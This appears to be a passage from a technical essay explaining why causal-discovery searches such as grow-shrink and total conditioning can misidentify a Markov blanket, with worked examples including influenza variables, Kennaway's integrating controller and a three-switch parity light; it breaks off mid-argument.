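# Why data can fail to identify a system's Markov blanket: unfaithfulness, determinism, hidden variables, selection and small samples

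## What a Markov blanket is and how it is estimated from data

A Markov blanket of a target variable, such as whether a patient has influenza, is a set of other variables that screens the target off from the rest of the system. Once a doctor knows the values of the variables in the blanket, she can learn nothing more about whether the patient has influenza from anything else in the system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the idea in 1988. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have since used it to choose which measurements to keep when predicting a quantity, and to work out which variables in a system influence which.

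The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use the idea more ambitiously, treating the interface between an organism and its surroundings as a Markov blanket. If they are right, one could in principle find organisms, and perhaps agents of any kind, by recording many variables and estimating the blankets among them, without deciding beforehand where the agents are.

Any conclusions about the blanket then depend on the estimate, which can be wrong for several reasons. Two influences can cancel each other, one sensor can duplicate another, or an unrecorded variable can affect several recorded ones. The data can also leave out every case that failed some filter, or the sample can be too small to reveal a dependence that exists. Most of these errors occur because the system doesn't meet the conditions under which the algorithm was proved to work, rather than because of a fault in the algorithm.

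### A causal graph with five variables

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Five variables describing a patient are enough for all the definitions:

- A: exposure to the influenza virus
- T: influenza infection (the target)
- B: a bacterial infection
- C: fever
- D: the thermometer reading

The arrows run A → T → C ← B, and C → D.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines the arrows by intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to different values changes the distribution of Y. Bringing down a fever with a drug changes the thermometer reading, but holding the thermometer under a hot tap doesn't change the fever, so the arrow runs from the fever (C) to the reading (D) and not the other way.

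The parents of T are the variables with arrows into it (here A), and its children are the variables its own arrows point to (here C). Its co-parents are the other parents of its children (here B). The descendants of a variable are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards. The standard theory also requires that no chain of arrows lead back to where it started.

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a set S if, for anyone who already knows S, learning Y does not change the probabilities of X:

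P(X | Y, S) = P(X | S), or in shorthand, X ⊥ Y | S.

In the example, A ⊥ C | T. Exposure to the virus makes fever more likely only by causing infection, so once a doctor knows whether the patient has influenza, knowing about the exposure doesn't help predict the fever.

The graph implies a whole list of such independences, and d-separation is the rule for reading them off. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, state it in terms of paths, which may run along arrows in either direction. A collider on a path is a variable with both of the path's arrows pointing into it. A set S blocks a path in either of two situations:

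- S contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there.
- The path has a collider, and S contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants.

S d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

C is a collider on the path T → C ← B. When S is empty, the path is blocked, and influenza and bacterial infections occur independently. Adding C to S opens the path. Among patients with a fever, ruling out a bacterial infection makes influenza more likely, because it removes another possible cause of the fever. Conditioning on the thermometer reading D has the same effect, but weaker, since the reading is evidence of the fever.

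For example, suppose the five variables are continuous severities. Let A and B be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let T = A + noise, C = T + B + noise and D = C + noise, where each noise term is independent with variance 1. The correlation between T and B is 0. Their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for another variable, is −0.58 given C and −0.41 given D alone. It is negative because, at a fixed level of fever, a more severe case of one infection leaves less of the fever to be explained by the other.

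### Why the co-parent belongs in the boundary

The set {A, B, C} is a Markov blanket of T because D is the only variable outside it, and C blocks the only path from T to D. The set {A, B, C, D} is trivially a blanket too, since it leaves nothing outside. The interesting object is therefore the Markov boundary, a blanket from which no variable can be dropped. The set {A, B, C} is a Markov boundary. A and C are direct neighbours of T, and no other variable can replace them. B has no direct link to T, but it must stay because the boundary has to include C, and conditioning on C makes B informative about T.

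The algebra gives the same answer. In a loop-free graph with no hidden common causes, the joint probability factorises into one term per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(A, B, T, C, D) = P(A) P(B) P(T | A) P(C | T, B) P(D | C).

To get the probability of T given everything else, keep only the factors in which T appears, because the others are constant as T varies:

P(T | A, B, C, D) ∝ P(T | A) P(C | T, B).

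A, B and C appear on the right and D does not. B enters through the last factor because how strongly a fever indicates influenza depends on whether the patient also has a bacterial infection. The same cancellation occurs in any such graph, so the boundary of a variable always consists of its parents, children and co-parents. Many authors, including Pellet and Elisseeff, use "Markov blanket" to mean this smallest set, so the term is ambiguous.

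### From the graph to the distribution

A variable's graphical boundary consists of its parents, children and co-parents, so identifying it directly requires the causal graph. Researchers rarely have the graph, but they can use samples to test conditional independences. A minimal blanket according to those independences is a statistical boundary. Two assumptions connect the graph to the distribution.

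The Markov condition is the assumption that every separation in the graph appears as an independence in the distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that we can expect it to hold when the graph has no loops and the unexplained noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the distribution comes from a separation in the graph. It rules out independences that arise by numerical coincidence, such as when two influences of equal size and opposite sign cancel.

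Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) argue in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* that, under the Markov condition alone, the statistical boundary is a subset of the graphical one, so an estimate can miss real neighbours of the target even with unlimited data. Adding faithfulness makes the two boundaries coincide. The Markov condition makes the graphical boundary a blanket in the distribution, but this guarantees only that at least one statistical boundary lies inside it. If there are several, others may include variables from outside.

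The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations require a coincidence, because the probability of an exact cancellation is zero when a causal model's parameters are drawn at random. Lee and colleagues accept this theorem but note that it depends on somewhat arbitrary choices about which sets of models count as negligible. They also point out that variables that are dependent in a faithful system can appear independent in a sample by chance, which they regard as quite common.

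### Two ways to search for the boundary

In 1999 Margaritis and Thrun, in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*, published the grow-shrink search. For a target T it runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Grow: while some variable outside S is dependent on T given S, add it to S.
3. Shrink: while some variable in S is independent of T given the rest of S, remove it.
4. Return S.

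With the linear model above, and unlimited data so that the tests make no mistakes, the growing phase goes like this if the search takes the variables in alphabetical order:

| S so far | Variable under test | Partial correlation with T | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | A | 0.71 | add A |
| {A} | B | 0 | pass over |
| {A} | C | 0.58 | add C |
| {A, C} | B | −0.50 | add B |
| {A, B, C} | D | 0 | stop growing |

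B fails its first test but passes its second, because by then S contains the collider. The search therefore has to retest variables it has already rejected. In this run the shrinking phase removes nothing. If the search had started with D, whose plain correlation with T is 0.63, it would have added D, then A, B and C, and the shrinking phase would have removed D because C makes it redundant.

Pellet and Elisseeff proposed a more direct method, total conditioning:

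1. For each variable X, test whether X is dependent on T given all the other variables.
2. Keep X if it is.

In the example, the partial correlations of T with A, B, C and D, each given the other three, are 0.50, −0.50, 0.50 and 0, so the method keeps A, B and C in a single pass. X is in the boundary of Y exactly when Y is in the boundary of X, so one test per pair is enough to find every variable's boundary, which makes ten tests for these five variables.

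Total conditioning requires large conditioning sets. With yes-or-no variables, a test that conditions on ten of them splits the data into 1,024 groups, so a study of 1,000 patients has fewer than one patient per group on average. Margaritis and Thrun prefer small conditioning sets for this reason, since larger groups make each test more reliable. In *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning*, Mokhtarian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) describe a choice between more tests with smaller conditioning sets and fewer tests with larger ones, and advise choosing according to the data at hand.

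### Composition and intersection

A blanket must make T independent of all the remaining variables jointly, but both methods test only one variable at a time, so neither tests whether its answer is a blanket. Inferring joint independence from these tests requires an extra rule, which differs between the two methods.

Some rules of conditional independence hold in every distribution. One of them, which Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, takes as his starting point, gives a safe way to build up a joint statement: T ⊥ {X, Y} | S holds exactly when T ⊥ X | S and T ⊥ Y | S ∪ {X}. So it is always legitimate to show that X is irrelevant, and then that Y is irrelevant to someone who knows X. The search methods need shortcuts that are not always legitimate:

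- Composition: if T ⊥ X | S and T ⊥ Y | S, then T ⊥ {X, Y} | S.
- Intersection: if T ⊥ X | S ∪ {Y} and T ⊥ Y | S ∪ {X}, then T ⊥ {X, Y} | S.

The growing phase of grow-shrink relies on composition. It stops when each variable outside S, taken singly, is independent of T given S. Applying composition repeatedly then shows that all the variables outside S are jointly independent of T given S. Without composition, the search can stop even though two excluded variables together provide information about T that neither provides alone, as happens with parity rules. The shrinking phase does not require composition. If S is a blanket and one of its members is independent of T given the others, removing that member leaves a blanket, by the rule that holds in every distribution.

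Total conditioning relies on the intersection property. Its tests show only that each discarded variable is redundant given all the others, including the other discarded ones. Intersection justifies discarding them together. The proof in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) uses this argument, adding one more variable to the independence statement with each use of intersection. Without intersection, two variables, such as duplicated sensors, can each be redundant only because the other is present, and the method then discards both.

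According to Boege's survey, Gaussian distributions always satisfy composition, and they satisfy intersection unless some variable is an exact linear function of others. This is why both methods succeed on the numerical example. Outside the Gaussian case, one property can hold without the other. Intersection holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability, but weaker conditions are enough. When S is empty, one such condition can be checked with a diagram that has a point for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between two points if those values can occur together. If the diagram is all in one piece, intersection holds for X and Y whatever the target. Two identical sensors fail this condition because their diagram has a separate piece for each reading.

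No comparable condition exists for composition. Boege gives examples of distributions over three yes-or-no variables in which all eight combinations are possible and composition still fails, so adding a little noise to a system, which restores intersection, does not restore composition.

A distribution can have a unique Markov boundary without being faithful. The two properties are easy to confuse because papers that assume faithfulness often cite it as the reason for a single boundary. According to Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, faithful distributions always have a single boundary, but so does any distribution that satisfies intersection. A noisy parity rule, for example, is unfaithful, but its boundary is unique because the noise gives every combination of values a nonzero probability. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings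 via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) adds that intersection is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

Total conditioning returns exactly the variables that all boundaries of T share, even when its assumption fails. If X is independent of T given all the other variables, then those others form a blanket, and some boundary within that blanket omits X. Conversely, if some boundary omits X, then X is independent of T given all the other variables. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) shows that T has a unique boundary if and only if the shared variables themselves form a boundary. When T has several boundaries, the shared variables are not enough to screen T off.

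### The working assumptions

Interpreting an estimated Markov boundary causally requires several assumptions. The first is faithfulness, meaning that the conditional independencies in the distribution are exactly those the graph implies. Faithfulness also guarantees the composition and intersection properties.

She also has to assume that there are no latent variables, meaning unmeasured variables that influence the data. Mokhtarian and colleagues, like Pellet and Elisseeff, assume specifically that no two measured variables share an unmeasured cause. An unmeasured variable in the middle of a chain also matters. If a hospital recorded the thermometer reading but not the fever, T's boundary among the recorded variables would be {A, B, D}. That boundary is correct for those variables but misleading about what influenza acts on directly.

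Selection bias is distortion that arises when a case's inclusion in the data depends on the variables under study. A study that enrols only patients whose thermometer reads above 38 degrees has in effect conditioned on D. Influenza and bacterial infection will be correlated in its data even if they are unrelated in the population, and no one could tell from the data that the enrolment rule produced the correlation.

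Finally, the independence tests have to be accurate. Margaritis and Thrun used chi-square tests at a 95% confidence threshold. At that level, a search that tests 100 irrelevant variables should admit about five by chance in a single round. They observed that their method tended to err by including too many variables. In small samples, the tests can also miss weak dependences, so the search leaves out variables that belong in the blanket.

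### Reading a blanket as the boundary of an agent

Friston's use of Markov blankets belongs to the free-energy principle, a mathematical framework on which self-organising systems keep up their exchanges with the environment by minimising a certain quantity, variational free energy. The framework needs a way to separate the system from its environment, and the blanket provides it. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, sets out the partition for a brain or a bacillus. Internal states are those inside the system, and external states are those of the world outside. Between them lie the blanket states, which come in two sorts. External states directly influence the sensory states, such as those of receptors. Internal states directly influence the active states, such as those of muscles, which in turn act on the world. The defining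 condition is an ordinary conditional independence:

internal ⊥ external | {sensory, active}.

The target is now a whole group of variables. The definition of a blanket covers that case without change.

Friston and others have used this partition to address where a mind ends and where a living system ends, and some have applied it to the Earth's climate in support of the Gaia hypothesis. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that this work confuses two things. They use "Pearl blanket" for a feature of a scientist's model, which specifies which variables in the model are redundant given which others, and "Friston blanket" for what is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets, and that treating blankets as real boundaries requires added metaphysical premises, on which the conclusion then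 mostly rests.

The boundary depends on which variables the model includes. Let T be an animal's decision to push a door, A what it sees, C the position of the door and B the wind. The graph has the same shape as before, so T's boundary is {A, B, C}, which makes the wind part of the animal's edge. If we also record M, the force that the animal's muscles exert, then T acts on M and M acts on the door. T's boundary becomes {A, M}, a sensor and an effector, as in Friston's scheme. The animal and the door are the same in both cases. This does not refute the stronger reading, since a defender can say that the list with M is better, but someone still has to choose the list.

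Finding such boundaries automatically would be useful for systems without an obvious edge. A cell's membrane can be found without an algorithm, but an ant colony or a firm has no such surface, and two observers may draw its edge in different places. A procedure that computed a partition from measurements would give them a criterion that both could check. It might also work on a large simulation in which nobody knows beforehand whether there are any agents.

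Even when all their assumptions hold, grow-shrink and total conditioning are not enough to find agents. They start from a target that somebody has chosen, while a search for agents also has to discover which variables are internal. Having a boundary doesn't distinguish internal variables from others, because every variable has one. For example, the thermometer reading has the boundary {C}.

The other gap is that a boundary is an unsorted set, and separating its sensory states from its active states requires knowing which way the arrows run. Margaritis and Thrun add further tests for this purpose. In the influenza graph, T and B are independent but become dependent given C, which shows that C is a common effect and fixes the arrows T → C and B → C. The direction of the link between A and T remains undetermined. Reversing it would leave every independence in the graph unchanged, so independence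 tests cannot determine which of the two causes the other, however much passive data is available. If T were the internal state of an agent, A could be either one of its sensors or one of its effectors.

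## A feedback controller: direct causes that leave almost no correlation

### An accidental cancellation

The simplest way for a search to miss a direct cause is for two dependences to cancel. Suppose a firm's head office spends X on advertising, and one of its branches spends Z, taking its lead from the head office. W is the firm's total advertising bill, which also includes some unrelated items. Measured as deviations from their averages,

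Z = X + e1

W = X + Z + e2,

where X, e1 and e2 are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. X influences both Z and W, and Z influences W, so the graphical boundary of X is {Z, W}.

The statistical boundary is smaller. Substituting for Z gives W = 2X + e1 + e2, so W has variance 6, and its covariance is 2 with X and 3 with Z. The covariance of X and Z is 1. The covariance that remains between X and Z given W is

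cov(X, Z | W) = cov(X, Z) − cov(X, W) cov(Z, W) / var(W) = 1 − (2 · 3)/6 = 0.

For normally distributed variables, zero covariance means independence, so Z adds no information about X once W is known. The statistical boundary of X is therefore {W}, and grow-shrink search and total conditioning both return it, even with unlimited data.

The zero comes from two opposite tendencies that cancel exactly. The branch follows the head office, so X and Z tend to rise together. But W is a collider, and among years with the same total bill, more spending by the head office leaves less for the branch. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) show in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that the tendencies cancel whenever the strength of X → Z equals the product of the strengths of X → W and Z → W. Here all three strengths are 1.

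{W} is the right set for predicting X, but it is wrong as a guide to what influences what. The data fit the chain X → W → Z perfectly, and if that graph were correct, changing the branch's budget would have no effect on the total.

Not every cancellation damages the boundary. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) uses the example of someone who exercises to burn calories and then eats more to compensate. Exercise may then have no correlation with net calories, but among days with the same amount of eating, more exercise still goes with fewer net calories. A search that has already added eating will find the link when it retests exercise. In a normal distribution without exact linear relations, a variable drops out of the boundary only if the cancellation holds given all the other variables, as it does for the advertising budgets.

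### The measure-zero defence

Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, call the improbability of such coincidences perhaps the most powerful and most often used defence of faithfulness. The strengths of the three arrows can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a cube that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The points where the effects cancel form a curved surface inside the cube. A surface has no volume (measure zero), so a point drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of landing on it.

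Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proves that the same is true of every loop-free graph over discrete variables, and credits Spirtes and co-authors with the result for normal ones. The proof is short:

1. An independence that the graph doesn't imply can hold only if the parameters satisfy some polynomial equation that most parameter values violate.
2. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume.
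3. A finite graph has finitely many of these independences, and finitely many sets of zero volume have zero volume between them.

A more recent result is not restricted to particular families of distributions. According to *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024), any distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for a graph has faithful distributions arbitrarily close to it, and every faithful distribution is surrounded by a region with no unfaithful ones. Researchers still use the older theorem. For example, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) cite it in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* to justify their own version of faithfulness.

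Meek suggested that the interesting problems for learning from data concern near violations of faithfulness. A test on a finite sample can't tell a very small correlation from zero, so the parameters that cause trouble include those close to the surface as well as those on it, and together they fill a region with positive volume. Uhler and colleagues found that this region can be surprisingly large even for ten variables with two neighbours each on average. For the three-variable graph with strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a rough calculation from their formulas (not a figure they report) puts the partial correlation of X and Z given W within 0.1 of zero about 14% of the time.

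The theorem and this criticism of it both treat the strengths of the arrows as random draws, so neither covers a system that was built or evolved to keep one of its own variables steady.

### Kennaway's controller

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems violate faithfulness as a matter of course. He means systems that use energy to hold some measured quantity near a set value in spite of outside influences, such as a thermostat, a car's cruise control or the regulation of body temperature in mammals. His simplest example has four variables:

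- P: the quantity that the controller senses, such as room temperature
- R: the reference, the value at which the controller tries to hold P
- O: the controller's output, such as heating
- D: the disturbance, meaning everything else that affects P, such as the weather

They obey two equations, in which dO/dt is the rate of change of O and k, the gain, sets how strongly the controller reacts:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

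P = O + D.

Engineers call this an integrating controller. It keeps increasing the heating until the room reaches the right temperature. It has no outdoor thermometer and senses only P, so D can affect O only through P.

Kennaway simulated this system for 1,000 seconds in steps of a thousandth of a second. He fixed R at 0, set k to 100 and let D vary smoothly and randomly with a standard deviation of 1. D took about a second to change appreciably, while the controller settled in about a hundredth of a second.

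| Pair | Direct influence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | D on P | 0.043 |
| O and D | none | −0.999 |

The two pairs with a direct causal link have correlations near zero, while the pair without one is almost perfectly correlated. To judge whether 0.043 differs from zero, Kennaway generated pairs of unrelated waveforms of the same length. Their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.023, so he treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero.

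Stability alone doesn't produce this pattern. Kennaway contrasts the controller with a ball in a bowl, pushed by a varying force. The ball also resists displacement, but it settles in a position proportional to the push, so its position and the restoring force both correlate strongly with the push. The integrating controller instead keeps adjusting its output until no displacement is left.

### Where the three correlations come from

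With R at 0, the first equation says that P = −(1/k) dO/dt. Apart from a constant factor, the temperature is the rate of change of the heating, and a variable that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. To see why, note that O · dO/dt is the rate of change of O²/2. Its average over a period of length T is therefore

(O(T)² − O(0)²) / 2T.

O is bounded, so the numerator can't keep growing, and the average shrinks towards zero as T increases. Intuitively, the heating passes through any given level about as often on the way up as on the way down, so you can't tell from its level whether it is rising or falling. The remaining 0.002 is about the size of error you would expect from approximating a continuous process with steps of a thousandth of a second.

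The correlation between O and P is zero at every positive gain k, so choosing the gain at random would not avoid it. Meek's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only graphs without loops, and here P and O influence each other.

The other two correlations follow from P = O + D. Since D = P − O, and O and P are uncorrelated,

cov(P, D) = var(P) − cov(P, O) = var(P).

Dividing the covariance of P and D by their standard deviations gives their correlation, which equals the standard deviation of P over that of D. Kennaway measures the controller's performance by the inverse of this ratio, called the disturbance rejection ratio, which was 23.2 in his simulation. The correlation between P and D must therefore be 1/23.2, or 0.043. The same equation gives a correlation of −√(1 − 1/23.2²), or −0.999, between O and D.

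Kennaway rounds both small correlations to zero and writes that collecting more data would not reveal stronger ones. This is right about O and P, but the correlation between P and D is small, not zero, and a large enough sample would detect it. It vanishes only in the limit of perfect control.

Even measures more sensitive than correlation cannot detect the link between O and P from widely spaced samples. Kennaway discusses this problem for a voltage applied to a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage is a sine wave, plotting current against voltage traces an ellipse, and a measure such as mutual information would reveal the connection. If the voltage varies randomly, and the samples are further apart than the time over which it stays correlated with itself, the plot is a shapeless cloud and every measure of dependence tends to zero.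 The controller's disturbance is normally distributed and its equations are linear, so O and P at any one moment are also fully independent. Only measurements close enough together to follow the trajectories can show the relation between them.

### What the two searches return

Suppose an analyst has snapshots of O, P and D and wants to find the boundary of P. P's graphical boundary is {O, D}, because both act on P directly.

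In a grow-shrink search, O fails its first test because its correlation with P is zero, and D usually fails too unless the sample is large. The search then stops and returns the empty set, which wrongly implies that the room's temperature is unrelated to the heating and the weather.

If D passes its test, the search adds O at the next step, because P − D = O and so the correlation between P and O given D is exactly 1. The search therefore returns either nothing or the whole boundary. With unlimited data it would return the whole boundary, since normal distributions satisfy composition, so the failure is due entirely to sample size.

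Kennaway doesn't calculate how large the sample would have to be, but the standard formula for detecting a correlation gives an estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 1/r at the usual 95% threshold, an analyst needs about 7.85 × r² independent samples:

| Disturbance rejection ratio | Correlation of P and D | Independent samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23.2 (Kennaway's simulation) | 0.043 | about 4,200 |
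| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 8 million |

In Kennaway's set-up, samples must be about a second apart to be independent, so the first case would require about 70 minutes of recording and the second about three months. By the same arithmetic, a grow-shrink search with 100 samples would return the empty set about nine times in ten.

Total conditioning does much better. It tests P against O given D, and P against D given O. Both partial correlations are 1, so it returns {O, D} from a handful of samples. The exact relation P = O + D causes no problem here, because O and D can't replace each other the way duplicated sensors can.

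This success depends on recording the whole disturbance, which is rarely possible. Kennaway's third example splits D into a recorded part, which accounts for 90% of its variance, and an unrecorded remainder. When all of D was recorded, the sum of O and D was identical to P. The sum of O and the recorded part has a correlation of only 0.13 with P. Total conditioning would test the partial correlation of P and O given the recorded part, which is also about 0.13 when calculated from Kennaway's correlations. Detecting this would take about 460 samples. At a rejection ratio of 1,000, with the same tenth of the variance missing, it would take about a million. The correlation is weak because a good controller makes the variations in P much smaller than even a modest unrecorded disturbance. Kennaway notes that it becomes weaker as the controller works better.

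Even with plenty of data and a complete record of D, an analyst can get the direction of the arrows wrong. O and P are independent but become dependent given D, so the usual test for a common effect gives O → D ← P, which would mean that the heating and the room temperature jointly cause the weather. The snapshots fit this graph because it implies exactly the independences they contain. Kennaway points out more generally that the data from each of his controllers are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the real one.

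In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) study a related problem in systems where a variable responds to a lasting change in a stimulus and then returns to its original value. They use a model of a protein signalling pathway to show that this behaviour can lead causal discovery algorithms to orient arrows misleadingly.

### Should we expect evolved systems to be unfaithful?

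In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) accepts the measure-zero theorem but denies that it tells us how often we will meet unfaithful systems. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people use them constantly because they don't pick numbers at random from the number line. Similarly, biologists study not randomly assembled systems but organisms that have survived, often because their internal processes balance one another.

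Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and the seasons. They can seal off their mantle, which stops the exchange of water and salts with the sea, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. The outside salinity affects the inside of the cell in several ways, but these effects cancel over the range that the animals normally encounter, so the two are independent. If the strengths of these mechanisms once varied at random, animals with badly matched pumps would have died of ion imbalances, and the survivors would disproportionately be those in which the effects cancelled. Biologists know that salinity matters to slugs, so they would respond to the independence by looking for a regulating mechanism, while an analyst with only the data would conclude that there was no connection.

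An obvious objection is that natural selection can't produce an exact match, so the slugs are strictly speaking faithful. Andersen replies that this makes no difference to someone who doesn't already know the causal graph. The data can still contain independences that the system itself doesn't have, for several reasons:

- The mismatch may be smaller than the error of measurement.
- The measurements may be too slow. A process that recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds will look undisturbed to an instrument that samples every 500.
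- The system may oscillate slightly around its target, and an instrument that samples at the same frequency will always record the same point in the cycle.

An experiment could expose the mismatch, but choosing the right experiment usually requires the causal graph that the analyst is trying to find.

I find this reply convincing, though Andersen's account of balanced strengths understates the case. The output and input of Kennaway's controller are uncorrelated at every gain, so no strengths need to match. A lineage that evolved such a feedback loop would get the independence without selection having to tune any quantity precisely.

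### Weinberger's reply

Weinberger agrees that regulated systems violate faithfulness and are widespread, but denies that this undermines causal inference. Weinberger's example is the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again.

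Suppose the load on the engine changes briefly. In a graph with a separate copy of each variable for every moment, a chain of arrows leads from the load at the start to the engine's speed a hundred steps later, but if the governor works, the two are uncorrelated. Weinberger points out that the influence dies out along the chain rather than being cancelled by a second path, so the argument that exact cancellations are improbable doesn't apply. Even a pendulum with friction behaves this way, because its position in an hour doesn't depend on a push it receives now. Strictly, the influence may never reach zero, but it soon becomes too small for any realistic sample to detect.

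Weinberger defends causal inference by arguing that each model is sound at its own time scale. In a dynamic model, which describes the engine while it is still adjusting, speed influences the angle of the arms. In an equilibrium model, which describes the engine after it has settled, the load determines the steam supply, the steam supply determines the angle, and the angle helps to determine the speed, so the arrow between angle and speed is reversed. Faithfulness fails only if someone applies the dynamic model to times when the engine has already settled. Weinberger even regards the failure as useful. Simple causal claims about complicated systems can be true because so many short-term influences die out. For example, switching on an oven in a room with a thermostat isn't a cause of the room's temperature in the long run.

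*Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) points out that the governor, contrary to a common description, doesn't hold the engine's speed constant. Its valve opens further only if the arms drop, and the arms drop only if the engine slows down, so a heavier load leaves the engine running slightly slower. The governor instead matches the supply of steam to the load. Holding a quantity constant requires an integrating controller like Kennaway's. Only some regulators should therefore produce correlations of exactly zero, while others should leave weak but real ones.

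Weinberger's method can be applied to Kennaway's controller, although neither author does so. At equilibrium P equals R, and O takes whatever value makes up the difference between P and D. The equilibrium graph is then R → P → O ← D. This fits Kennaway's second simulation, in which R also varies. There, P has a correlation of 0.998 with R and −0.031 with D, while O has a correlation of about 0.72 in absolute value with each of R, P and D. On this view, grow-shrink is correct to return the empty set when R is fixed, because in the long run the temperature of a well-regulated room doesn't depend on the weather.

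This is a good defence of the equilibrium model, but it is less helpful to someone trying to discover a boundary from data, because they don't know which time scale the data represent. Equilibrium models also fail under some interventions. If someone holds the room's temperature fixed by other means, the controller's loop no longer works and the equilibrium graph no longer describes the system. Weinberger acknowledges the worry that an algorithm run on equilibrium data gives no warning of this, and answers it by starting from the dynamic model, which a blanket search doesn't have.

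Faster measurement doesn't necessarily help either. Kennaway repeated his simulations with disturbances that changed ten times faster than the controller could respond, so that it never reached equilibrium. The pattern of correlations changed, but O and P remained uncorrelated, as follows from the argument about rates of change. An analyst has to use either the order of the measurements in time or experiments. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) offers a way to recover the structure from experiments even where effects cancel.

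### Why agents are the hard case

In Friston's partition, P would be a sensory state, O an active state and D part of the external world. An agent that regulates what it senses is a controller of the kind Kennaway describes, and its behaviour removes the correlations of the variables that should mark its boundary.

Suppose someone records a mammal's body temperature, its sweating and the surrounding air temperature over many days. Sweating rises and falls with air temperature, while body temperature barely changes. A grow-shrink search on a modest number of snapshots would link sweating directly to air temperature and leave body temperature unconnected to either. The inferred boundary would include sweating but omit the sensed body temperature that drives it.

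Kennaway describes how this also misleads people. A candle beside a room thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat turns the heating down. Someone who had found the furnace, but not the thermostat, might notice that the furnace produces less heat when the candle is lit and look for the mechanism by which it detects candles. No such mechanism exists, because the thermostat responds only to its own temperature and can't distinguish a candle from a crowd of people or a warm day.

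An agent is easier to detect when its goals change, but a search on P would probably still miss O and D, the two variables that act on P directly. P closely follows the varying R, so the search would soon add R. The part of P left unexplained would then be the small error R − P, which in Kennaway's simulation has a correlation of −0.002 with O and −0.024 with D. The search would probably stop there and return {R}. R does belong to the graphical boundary, since it is a co-parent of P (both act on O). But R is also the hardest of the four variables to record, because in a living organism it is somewhere inside the body and may be difficult to find.

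The number of samples needed grows with the square of the rejection ratio, so if an agent regulates a quantity ten times better, detecting the link between that quantity and the outside world takes about a hundred times as much data. With a fixed amount of data, this kind of search tends to find the sensory boundaries of poor regulators, and of things that don't regulate at all, before those of competent agents.

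## Parity rules and small samples: dependences that one-at-a-time tests miss

### A light with three switches

A direct cause can also go undetected in a system that regulates nothing. Many stairwells have a switch on every landing, and flipping any of them turns the same light on or off. Suppose three switches, X1, X2 and X3, are each up half of the time, independently of the others. The light, Y, is on when an odd number of switches are up, except that a loose connection puts it in the wrong state 10% of the time. This is a parity rule, meaning that the outcome depends on whether a count is odd or even. With two switches, the rule is called XOR, for "exclusive or". Lee and colleagues use the same distribution, with three fair coins in place of the switches, as their main example of an unfaithful system.

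Each switch acts directly on the light, so the graphical boundary of Y is {X1, X2, X3}. But an observer who knows the position of one switch, or of two, can't predict the light any better than before:

| Switches known | Probability that the light is on |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| one | 50% |
| two | 50% |
| all three | 90% or 10% |

If two switches are up, for instance, the third is still equally likely to be up or down, and its position determines whether the number of up switches is odd.

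Grow-shrink search begins by testing each switch on its own. It finds all three independent of the target, so it stops and returns the empty set. More data can't help, because the independences are exact. The same thing happens if the target is one of the switches, since the distribution is symmetric in all four variables. An analyst who ran the search on every variable would conclude that all four were unrelated.

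Total conditioning finds the switches. It tests the light against X1 given X2 and X3 by sorting the observations into four groups according to the positions of X2 and X3. Within each group, the light and X1 have a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8, which a few dozen observations are enough to detect.

This success depends on the kind of test. Partial correlation worked for the influenza example, but it would detect no dependence here because it is calculated from the ordinary correlations between pairs of variables, which are all zero. The analyst needs a test that compares observations within groups and allows the direction of the relationship to differ between groups.

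Total conditioning also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of groups. If the data included ten more such variables unrelated to the light, 100 observations would contain on average only about one pair that fell in the same group and could be compared.

The measure-zero theorem does apply to this example, because the independences hold only if the switches are up exactly half of the time. If they are up slightly more often, the system is faithful and grow-shrink will succeed with enough data. The formula used for the controllers gives the number of observations that the first step of the search needs:

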